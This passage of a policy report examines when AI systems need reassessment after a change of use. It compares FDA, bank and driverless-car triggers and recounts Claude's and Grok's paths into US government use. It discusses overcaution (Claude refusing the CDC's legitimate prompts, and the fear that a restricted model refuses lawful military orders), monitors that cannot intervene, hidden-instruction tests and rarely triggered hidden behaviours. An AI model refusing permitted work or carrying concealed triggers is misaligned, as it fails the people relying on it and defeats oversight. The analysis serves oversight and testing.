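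Both arguments are sound, but they apply most strongly to different uses. Delay is hard to justify for a tool that drafts maintenance schedules. A few more weeks with the previous model is usually acceptable for a tool that feeds a target list, unless the old model has a dangerous flaw or the new one fills an urgent need.

### What a 30-day reassessment could test

Thirty days is enough for a useful reassessment if the unit prepares before the new model comes out. Testers could run the old and new models on the same archived reports and have analysts examine the cases where the summaries differ. They could plant hidden instructions in documents, check that the model's summaries preserve the uncertainty expressed in the reports, and confirm that safeguards still work on the classified network. They could also give analysts some summaries with deliberate errors and count how many errors the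 analysts catch. Chateigner recommends keeping test questions secret, which should be easier when the questions are already classified.

Rare errors are the main difficulty. Suppose ten analysts each check five summaries a day against the original reports. In 20 working days they would check 1,000. If they found no serious errors, the true rate could still be well above zero. The highest rate, p, that remains plausible at 95% confidence after n checks without an error satisfies

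(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3 / n.

For 1,000 checks, p is about 0.3%. A command that produced 2,000 summaries a day could have up to six serious errors daily even if the test found none. To lower p to one in 10,000, the same team would need 30,000 checks, or 600 working days. Testers can do better if they know which kinds of report are most likely to cause mistakes and concentrate on those.

To answer some questions, testers need more time more than they need more staff. In a month, they can't observe whether analysts will stop opening the original reports after half a year of good summaries, or how an enemy will write its messages once it suspects that a model is reading them. Reports from a past war may also be unrepresentative of reports from the next one.

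The 30 days also have to cover installation and security checks. Anthropic issued Claude Fable 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November, so a unit that followed every release would soon have to start again. The January target calls for deploying the latest model but does not order units to retire the previous one. A command could therefore give the new model to its maintenance planners within the month and keep the old one on target files until the longer tests were done.

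## Triggers in medicine, banking and automated driving

Regulators of medical devices, banks and driverless cars have long dealt with products put to new uses, and they use different triggers for re-approval. For a medical device, the trigger is a change in the purpose its manufacturer claims for it. For a bank's model, it is a use the bank has not tested. For a driverless car, it is driving on roads or in conditions that the company's permit does not cover.

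### Medical devices and intended use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The device's intended use is its general purpose, such as finding disease in photographs of the retina. Its indications for use are more specific and name the condition and the patients, such as diabetic eye disease in adults.

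The FDA can infer a maker's intent from a product's advertising, labels and design, and from how the company sells it. A company therefore cannot avoid regulation by printing "not a medical device" on software that its sales staff present to hospitals as a way to find strokes.

Most moderate-risk devices that need FDA clearance get it through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The maker must file again before it makes a major change to the intended use, or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a retinal screening tool might require a new submission because its accuracy could fall. Selling the same tool to detect a different disease, such as glaucoma, would almost certainly require one, even if the code stayed the same. Selling a prescription device directly to the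 public would too.

The maker first decides whether a change requires a submission. If it concludes that none is required, it records its reasons in its own files, which FDA may inspect later.

A change of institution does not set off this trigger. A second hospital can buy the retinal tool for the same disease and the same kind of patient without anyone filing anything. So a drop in accuracy from one hospital to another, such as researchers found with Epic's sepsis model, would not lead to re-approval under this rule.

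### Changes that FDA approves in advance

Makers of AI software may want to release several new versions a year, and submitting each one for review would be slow. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, the method for developing and testing each one, and the likely benefits and risks. A change that follows the plan then needs no further submission.

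Suppose the maker of the retinal tool plans to retrain it for two more camera models. The plan might require at least 2,000 test images from each camera, a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 85%. If the retrained version reaches 93% sensitivity and 88% specificity on one camera, the maker can release it for that camera. If its sensitivity on the other is only 87%, the maker has to improve it or make a new submission.

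A maker cannot use a plan to give a device a new intended use, and FDA generally accepts only narrow changes to the indications. The maker could use a plan to add support for another camera, but not to add detection of glaucoma. This limit makes sense because FDA weighed the device's risks against its benefits for one purpose, and missing a case of glaucoma has different consequences from missing a case of diabetic eye disease.

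The same arrangement would suit an agency that wants new versions of a language model quickly. It could agree in advance to accept any version that passes a fixed test on the agency's own pay slips, but still require a new decision before staff use the model for anything else.

### A general chatbot and health questions

People ask chatbots about their symptoms regardless of what the developer says the product is for. On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised two guidance documents that affect how it treats such products. One covers general wellness products, and the other covers clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals make decisions.

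Lawyers disagree about how much the documents changed and whether they address chatbots. Foley's *Digital Health Policy* describes them as addressing AI chatbots and relaxing restrictions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that neither document specifically mentions AI, although FDA's commissioner presented both as ways to promote AI innovation. They consider the changes more than minor and find it unusual that FDA did not ask for public comment. Innolitics' *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* (2026) describes mostly tighter definitions and new examples, with a few real policy changes.

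The wellness policy covers low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle, for example through better sleep or more exercise. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA’s 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises companies to check that their claims, labels and marketing concern general wellness rather than specific diseases.

Decision-support software falls outside device regulation only if it meets several statutory conditions. It must serve a health professional who can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and it must not analyze medical images or certain other signals. FDA's 2026 guidance loosens its approach slightly. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements just because software offers a doctor a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. Time-critical uses and references to disease can still bring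 a product under FDA's oversight, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*.

A company could present one language model in four ways.

| How the company presents the model | Likely status |
|---|---|
| An assistant for writing, coding and general questions | Not a medical device |
| A coach for sleep and exercise | A wellness product, outside device requirements |
| A tool that suggests treatments to doctors and shows the guidelines behind each suggestion | Decision support outside device regulation, if doctors can check the reasoning |
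| An app that tells people whether their chest pain is a heart attack | A medical device |

A user could ask any of these products the same question about chest pain and get much the same answer. The condition that decision support must serve a professional is sensible, because members of the public did poorly with chatbots in the study by Bean and colleagues. But a company that makes no medical claims can reach the same people without meeting that condition.

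Whether FDA regulates a borderline product depends heavily on how the company describes it. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it told users that the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Such a statement does not bind FDA, which can also consider the product's design and marketing, but it makes regulation harder to justify.

A trigger based on claims may also discourage useful testing. A developer that published results on how well its general chatbot recognized heart attacks would give people evidence they need. But it might also appear to be promoting the chatbot for that purpose, so its lawyers could reasonably prefer that it not publish them.

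### Europe's rule for older devices

The EU's guidance on significant changes, MDCG 2020-3, has a narrower scope, covering devices still sold under the EU's old medical device directives. The EU has replaced those directives with a stricter regulation, but lets companies keep selling many devices with old certificates during a transition period. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2020-3* (2026) explains that a company loses this right for a device if it significantly changes the device's design or intended purpose. It must then get full certification under the new regulation before selling the changed device.

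The guidance, published in 2020 and since revised, gives makers flowcharts for deciding which changes are significant. Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2020) describes the flowchart for intended purpose, which makes an exception for changes that only limit that purpose. The maker of a retinal tool could stop offering it for patients over 80 and keep its old certificate, but could not keep the certificate if it extended the tool to children. The software flowchart generally treats a new algorithm or a new diagnostic feature as significant and a bug fix as minor.

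An agency could easily copy the distinction between narrowing and widening a purpose. Staff could then drop a use without approval but would need approval to add one. The EU rule is also clearer than the AI Act's exemption for older systems, which mentions only changes in design and leaves some doubt about whether a new purpose would end the exemption.

During the transition to the new regulation, a modest improvement to an algorithm could force a company to certify the whole device again, so the company may leave a known fault in place until the transition ends. For a device already certified under the new regulation, the maker may need approval from its notified body for a change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use, but the body can focus its review on the change.

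### Off-label use

These rules mostly bind manufacturers. A doctor can use a device for a new purpose without the manufacturer doing anything, which is called off-label use. Under US law, FDA's device rules do not limit a health practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition, as long as the practitioner has a legitimate relationship with the patient.

Suppose FDA has cleared a tool for finding bleeding in brain scans of adults, and a neurologist with no radiologist available uses it on a ten-year-old's scan. The manufacturer does not need a new submission, because it has not changed what it claims for the tool. Knowing that some doctors do this would not by itself create a new intended use. But if the manufacturer's sales staff started recommending the tool to children's hospitals, FDA could treat that as evidence of a new intended use.

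There are good reasons to let doctors use medical products in ways the label doesn't cover. Companies often don't test products on children or on people with rare diseases, because the trials are difficult and the market is small. A doctor who had to wait for a new label might have nothing to offer such patients. The doctor also knows the patient, and answers to a licensing board and the courts for a careless choice.

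But professional judgment cannot replace evidence. David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that 21% of US office prescriptions for a sample of common drugs were off-label, and that 73% of those had little or no scientific support. Software differs from drugs, but doctors are at least as likely to lack evidence about it, because it may have changed since anyone last studied it.

The argument for off-label use is also weaker when an institution makes the choice. If the hospital runs the brain-scan tool on every child's scan, a committee has decided once for thousands of patients, and no doctor has weighed the risks for each one. The statute protects a practitioner's authority, so it less clearly covers the hospital's decision. A hospital could reasonably leave the neurologist free to use the tool in an emergency and still run its own tests before making its use routine.

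General-purpose models fit the idea of off-label use poorly because they often have no approved medical use to depart from. The VA clinicians who drafted clinical notes with office chat tools, for example, had no label to ignore. Outside medicine, the user may also lack a doctor's training and personal responsibility. A caseworker who tries the office AI assistant on a family's pay slip is doing something similar, but the family did not choose that caseworker and probably does not know about the assistant.

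### Bank models outside their tested use

US bank regulators hold a bank responsible for the models it uses, even if another company built them. Their main document for 15 years was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call it SR 11-7. The guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, which includes both simple credit-scoring formulas and neural networks.

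According to the guidance, models cause losses mainly because they contain errors or because banks misuse sound ones. The regulators were especially concerned about banks using a model "outside the environment for which it was designed". A bank might do this on purpose, by applying an old model to a new product, or without noticing, because its customers' behavior has changed.

Banks look for both problems through validation. Validators examine whether the model's design and assumptions make sense, compare its estimates with what happened, and keep monitoring it in use. The 2011 guidance expected banks to review each model at least once a year.

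Suppose a bank has validated a model that estimates how likely people are to default on car loans, and now wants to use it for loans to small businesses. The bank calculates its expected loss as

expected loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost after a default × amount lent

A bank lends $200 million. Its model predicts that 3% of that amount will default, and the bank expects to lose 60% of the amount that defaults, so the expected loss is $3.6 million. If 5% defaults instead, the loss is $6 million, and the bank has charged too little interest to cover it.

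The model might still rank the businesses correctly by risk. The bank could then use it to decide which borrowers to call first, but not to set interest rates. The 2011 guidance similarly says that accuracy matters for a model that forecasts values, and the ability to distinguish higher risks from lower ones matters for a model that ranks risks. Validators could find the error before the bank lends anything by running the model on old business loans. Waiting for the new loans to default might take a year or more.

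### Independent challenge

Validation works only if someone is able and willing to object. The 2011 guidance calls this "effective challenge" and says it depends on incentives, competence and influence. The challengers should be separate enough from the people who built the model, understand it well enough to find its faults, and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed or restricted.

The regulators did not think a model's users could do this alone, because users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. In 2012, for example, a JPMorgan Chase office adopted a new model that roughly halved its reported trading risk, which gave traders more room under their limits. The bank later found spreadsheet errors in the model, and lost about $6 billion on the trades.

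The same problem could arise at the benefits agency. Managers who want to clear a backlog may be pleased with an assistant that processes twice as many claims and have little reason to look for its mistakes. A reviewer who is not responsible for the backlog would be more likely to check.

### What replaced SR 11-7 in 2026

On April 17, 2026, regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps validation and effective challenge, and directly addresses redeployment. A bank that wants to use a model for something new should consider analyzing that use and where the model might fall short, and should review whether its existing controls are enough.

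A bank should generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent business need makes that impossible, the bank should explain the model's limits to the relevant people and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

The new text is a weak trigger, however, because it applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following it. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

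The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. It therefore covers a bank that applies its credit-scoring formula to a new kind of loan, but not one that gives the same job to a language model. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that general expectations about risk management still apply to such tools. The agencies planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

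In November, the OCC (2026) published a separate framework to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents. Under the framework, a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, even if the technology is simple. The OCC gives the example of a basic rules-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

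The OCC's supervisory framework for bank use of super intelligence comes close to a trigger based on the deployment setting. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says that a bank may record what a system is for, who can use it, which data it can open and what actions it can take, both before deployment and after a material change. A bank may also assess each use separately. If it moved a drafting assistant into payments, nearly every line of that record would change. These steps are optional, because the framework creates no enforceable requirements.

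State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published similar material for examiners in September: questions, document lists and risk tiers. By asking questions, an examiner can find a new use of AI that the bank never recorded, but only after that use has started.

### Where a driverless car may go

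An automated driving system has an operational design domain, the set of conditions its maker designed it to work in, including the area, types of road, speeds, weather and time of day. A car could be very safe on dry city streets at 30 miles per hour and unsafe on a foggy freeway.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on April 28, 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026). The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to get an amended permit before it does any of the following:

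- changes the vehicle's level of automation;
- drives on a new type of road;
- raises the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour above the permit's limit;
- enters a new geographic area;
- removes a restriction in the permit, such as a ban on driving in fog;
- adds a different make or model of vehicle;
- changes the days or hours of operation.

Several of these changes could happen with the same software. The DMV measures any increase in speed from the approved permit, so a company cannot avoid review by adding 10 miles per hour twice and claiming that neither step was large enough to count.

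The company must submit an updated safety case and, for most cars, drive at least 25,000 test miles in autonomous mode across the intended domain, half the distance required for a first permit. Heavy trucks need 250,000 miles for an amendment and a million for a first permit. The company must also notify local authorities and certify that its vehicles are designed so they cannot drive themselves outside the approved domain. It cannot put the change into service until the DMV approves it.

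The mileage requirement can expose common problems but not rare ones. By the 3/n rule used earlier for intelligence summaries, 25,000 miles without a crash shows with 95% confidence only that the crash rate is below about one per 8,300 miles. American drivers have a police-reported crash roughly once every 500,000 miles. The DMV therefore has to rely on the rest of the safety case, including simulations and the company's record elsewhere.

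### Waymo's expansion

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recently won approval for a large expansion of this kind. The DMV approved the new areas in 2025, before the present rules, and the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services, approved them on August 14, 2026 (Maxwell, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, 2026). The new areas include Sacramento and San Diego (CBS News, *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego*, 2026).

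The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Waymo获批扩大自动驾驶出租车服务 涉及加州18个县* (2026) reports that Waymo's approved expansion of its driverless taxi service covers 18 California counties. Waymo applied to drive at all hours on roads with any speed limit, in rain, fog and hail, but not in widespread snow or ice. During the commission's review, which took nearly seven months, officials asked Waymo for more information about children riding alone and about what its cars would do in a power cut.

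Those questions concern the passengers and the city around the car, and have little to do with how well the software drives on an ordinary day. That is why a second approval was useful even though the DMV had already given its own.

Regulators can also narrow a company's permission. In November, the DMV ordered Waymo to stop driving on California's freeways. Waymo said the order followed recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways* (2026)). It could keep serving city streets while it worked on the freeway problem. Under the new rules, the DMV can restrict the roads, area, weather or hours in which a company drives, limit its fleet, or require a test driver in the car. The DMV can lift the restriction once the company shows that it has fixed the problem.

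The freeway order also shows that a trigger based on the operational design domain misses differences that nobody thought to list. A construction zone can change the lanes on a road that a company already has permission to use, so the car encounters new conditions without leaving its approved area.

Software updates are not on California's list either. A company could replace much of its driving software and keep using the same streets without an amended permit, as long as its certifications remained true and it did not add undisclosed functions. The permit has no end date, so the DMV would not review the new software at a scheduled renewal.

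### Which trigger suits a general-purpose model

| | Medical devices | Bank models | Driverless cars in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts a review | A new purpose, or a change that could affect safety | A use beyond the original application | A new area, road type, speed or other listed condition |
| Who first decides that it applies | The manufacturer | The bank | The company, but it needs state approval before starting |
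| Moves it can miss | The same purpose at a different hospital; off-label use | Gradual changes in use; generative AI is outside the main guidance | New software on approved roads; conditions that nobody listed |

California's trigger is the easiest to observe, because a car's computer can record its location and speed, and anyone can see an empty driver's seat on a freeway. A medical company's claims about a product are also public, but they don't show how patients use it. A bank's use of a model may be visible only to its own staff until an examiner asks about it.

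Medicine's trigger is the easiest to avoid through wording, as the four versions of the chatbot show, but banks and driving companies can avoid theirs this way too. A bank could describe a model's original application as "consumer lending" and then use it for car loans, credit cards and mortgages without appearing to go beyond that description. A driving company can ask for a very broad domain at the start, as Waymo did, and then enter many new towns without applying again. But the company must at least put its broad request to a regulator, the DMV, which can ask for evidence or refuse.

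The banking approach is the best starting point for a general-purpose model because it puts the duty on the organization that knows how people use the model, and it does not depend on what the developer advertises. But it needs a specific record of the original use and some consequence for ignoring the trigger, neither of which the US guidance provides.

The driving rules could make that record easier to enforce. A driverless car has to stay inside its domain, and the system around a language model also has boundaries that a computer can check, such as which staff can log in, which files the model can open and whether it can send a letter. The county could block its office assistant from opening benefit files until an official approved the new use.

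Such a boundary would catch a planned connection to the files but miss some informal uses. A caseworker could still copy the text of a family's pay slip into the chat window, and the access log would show only an ordinary session with the office assistant.

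## Claude and Grok in US government and defense use

The Defense Department seldom explains in public how it approved a particular AI model. Claude is a partial exception, because Anthropic sued the department in March 2026. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27 by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Claude entered defense use, which safeguards came with it and why the dispute arose. The parties disagree on few of those facts. The public record on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, consists mainly of announcements, press reports and letters from a senator, so it supports fewer conclusions.

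### Claude's route into the military

US defense and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. A federal appeals court connected this early use with "various military operations" in an order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In March 2025 the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. Defense contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government.

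Several official decisions supported this expansion. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 GSA and the Defense Department authorized Claude for FedRAMP High workloads and for impact levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive but unclassified information. In July Anthropic signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to work on integrating AI across the Defense Department. In August Anthropic and GSA agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

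Talks about a further deployment began that fall. The department wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. It told Anthropic to first drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

### Which safeguards came with the model

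Commercial Claude has three layers of protection. Claude Gov has weaker versions of at least two of them.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic also trains these models, and says they refuse less often when handling classified material |
| Monitoring | Safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | A monitor records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see them and the monitor cannot intervene |
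| Usage policy | Anthropic's ordinary rules apply | Looser rules allow foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but ban the two disputed uses |

The largest difference is in monitoring. On a defense system, the only safeguards against a forbidden request are the model's training and the contract. The risk scores could help if someone in the department reviews them, but it is unclear whether anyone does.

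Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts, and it cannot alter a model or switch it off once the department has installed it. The installed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can only supply a complete replacement, which the department tests before approving. The department therefore knows that its staff are using the version its testers examined. In this respect the arrangement is better than an ordinary cloud service, whose provider may replace the model and tell a civilian agency afterward.

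But Anthropic would learn of a redeployment only if somebody mentioned it, and the department later complained about a conversation like this. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, an executive at the company questioned the use of Claude in an operation when speaking to a defense software vendor. It is unclear whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the work, the legality of the work or something else. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection. Michael still cited the episode as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

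### The CDC's refused prompts

A model can also fail in a new setting because its safeguards are too strict. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work.

The court order does not describe the refused prompts, but they may well have concerned pathogens, since Anthropic's commercial safeguards are especially strict on biology and a disease agency routinely asks about pathogens. A filter that is sensible for consumers could disrupt epidemiologists' daily work even if its error rate is the same in both settings. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that it wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate questions about pathogens, and that these make up one in 1,000 prompts from the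 public but one in five at a health agency. The filter would then wrongly block 2 of every 100,000 public prompts and 400 of every 100,000 at the agency.

Relaxing the safeguard for the CDC was therefore reasonable, but it also changed the system. Someone should have checked that the new settings allowed the agency's real work and still blocked requests that no health agency needs to make. It is not public whether anyone did.

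The government later used the incident in court as evidence that Anthropic was unreliable. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the company had acted maliciously or negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution. The incident is better evidence that the CDC started with the wrong configuration. A short trial on the agency's past questions would probably have revealed this.

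### What the official decisions examined

None of the published evidence behind Claude's approvals concerns its performance in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

| Decision | What it covered | Published evidence on the disputed uses |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret facility clearance | Whether Anthropic could support classified projects | None |
| FedRAMP High and impact levels 4 and 5 | The security of the cloud service | None |
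| Agreement worth up to $200 million | Work to integrate AI across the department | None |
| GSA agreement | The supply of Claude Gov across government | None |
| Department's approval of each new model | Security, and behavior on prompts that imitate real tasks | None |

The last of these decisions comes closest to a reassessment. Before each new Claude model enters operational use, the department and outside cloud providers test it and compare its responses with those of a baseline model and of people. Anthropic answers questions and handles requests but does not run or supervise the tests.

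This is more testing than the department's critics sometimes assume, and prompts that imitate real tasks are much better evidence than a general benchmark. However, a new model triggers the tests, and it is unclear whether a unit must repeat them when it uses an approved model for a different purpose. The results are also secret, so the department may have tested Claude for uses unknown to outsiders.

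Anthropic has also published little, and appears to have released no test results for either disputed use. Amodei told Michael that the company's limits came from its training and testing of Claude and its knowledge of the model's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Outsiders therefore have only the company's word that Claude was not ready, and the department has published no evidence that it was.

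### The case for each side

Amodei said Anthropic set the limit on autonomous warfare because it did not think Claude could do this reliably, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible forms of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and it worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

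As with other usage limits, test results could settle doubts about reliability but not objections based on principle. Even the surveillance limit was partly about reliability. Testers could ask Claude to investigate foreign suspects in a set of fictional records and count how many Americans' files it opened without good reason. But the company also said that dropping its limits would contradict its founding values.

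The Defense Department's main argument was about authority. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Department spokesman Sean Parnell denied any interest in either disputed use, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If the department had no such interest, the limits would have had little practical effect on the military. The department could reply that it should not have to ask a company's permission for lawful operations, whether or not it plans to carry them out.

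There was also a practical argument that a commander under missile attack cannot wait for a software company to answer the phone. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. Thayer (2026) makes a broader point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position. Thayer argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty, even if it never intends sabotage.

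This is a strong objection to approving exceptions during an operation, but not to approving uses in advance. The two sides could have agreed on a test for a named mission, a date for the decision, and a rule for handling disagreement over the result. Without Anthropic's contractual ban, Directive 3000.09 would still have required testing and senior reviews for most autonomous weapons, though it does not cover surveillance.

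### The designation and its effects

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he said, the department would designate the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26, having repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

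On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal determinations followed on March 3, under two laws. Two days later, the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

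Civilian agencies acted faster. GSA and the Office of Personnel Management cut off access immediately, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a pending request to authorize a Claude model. One Anthropic partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

An agency that had tested Claude on its own work would have to test the replacement too. The president's order did not mention retesting, and offices that lost access within hours had no chance to compare the old model with a new one. An urgent security threat might justify such an abrupt cutoff, but the agencies were not reacting to a failure in their own use of Claude. They could have kept it for low-risk work while they tested a successor.

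The process also had no independent check. Under the department's regulations, the under secretary for intelligence should have made the assessment. Instead, the analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The California court also found no sign that officials had considered less intrusive measures, as the law required.

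### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged each determination in a different court and has so far won one case and lost the other.

The California case concerned a 2010 law that lets the defense secretary exclude suppliers from national security systems. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. Lin ruled that the law targets covert acts, not a company's open disagreement over contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand.

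Much of Lin's reasoning concerned the technology. Michael had written that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. The department offered no evidence that this was possible and later stopped relying on the claim. Its lawyers then argued that Anthropic could hide a harmful change in a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could try the same thing. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on whether it trusted Anthropic.

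The worry about hidden changes deserves more weight than the claim about remote control. Ordinary testing can miss behavior that appears only after a rare phrase or in an unusual situation, and a saboteur would choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. But this is true of every large model the department buys, so it is a reason to test each new version from any supplier thoroughly and keep the old one available.

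The second case went directly to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial control of military purchasing during a conflict. With the California ban already on hold, Anthropic was excluded from Defense Department contracts but could still work with other agencies, according to MeriTalk.

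At the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao asked about the unpredictability of AI models, while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation a "spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). On September 25, the court upheld the exclusion 2–1, with Henderson dissenting.

Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude was a national security risk covered by the 2018 law, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).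 The majority thought it was the secretary's job to weigh the risks of a new technology. Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The judges applied different statutes, so the two rulings conflict less than they appear to. They do differ on how far a court should defer to the secretary. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might commit sabotage and found none. The D.C. Circuit majority was willing to let the secretary act on the risk that a restricted model would fail at a bad moment.

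That danger is partly measurable. Anthropic cannot switch off an installed model, but the model might refuse an order, much as commercial Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts. The department could give Claude Gov several thousand realistic military requests and count the refusals. If the model refused one lawful request in 50 during a simulated air defense exercise, the department would have good reason to keep it out of air defense. That result would have little bearing on whether to use it for maintenance schedules.

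On October 13, Anthropic asked the appeals court for a rehearing, including by the full court. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed similar pro-government rulings three times since 2018. The petition was still pending in late November. Meanwhile, Lin's decision protects Anthropic's civilian business, and GSA expanded its discount deal for Claude in October.

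### Grok's failures as a consumer product

Grok reached the government by a different route. xAI built it into the social network X, where anyone could ask it questions in public. On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks there, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI apologized four days later and gave an unusually specific explanation. It said the cause was an update to the software around the X chatbot, independent of the underlying model. For about 16 hours, old instructions told Grok to be unafraid of offending people and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. It therefore repeated extremist views that it found in users' posts. xAI removed the instructions and said it had redesigned the system to prevent a repeat.

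A second problem appeared the same week with a new model, Grok 4. When users asked for its opinion on controversial subjects, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said. xAI said the model was trying to align itself with the company's views, and changed the model's instructions.

The July 8 posts are poor evidence of how Grok would behave in a government office if xAI's account of them is right. An agency's version would have different instructions and need not read posts from X. Still, the incident shows how much a developer can alter a system's behavior without changing the model. An agency that asked to be told only about model changes would not have heard about this update until the offensive posts appeared.

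Grok had another public failure in January 2026, when users of X got it to produce sexualized images of real people, including children. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and xAI restricted the image tool. Most government staff would never need image generation, so an agency could reasonably have dealt with the problem by leaving that feature switched off.

### Grok's route into government

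Six days after the "MechaHitler" posts, the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Google and Anthropic. xAI introduced its Grok for Government product line the same day. Asked about the antisemitic posts, the department's AI office told NBC News that several leading models had produced questionable output, and that the office would manage the risks while it developed prototypes.

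A prototype agreement does not put a model into operational use, so the department could reasonably have signed one before testing Grok. The later steps are harder to assess.

- In September 2025, GSA announced that federal agencies could buy Grok for 42 cents per agency for 18 months.
- In December 2025, the Defense Department announced that it would add Grok to GenAI.mil at impact level 5.
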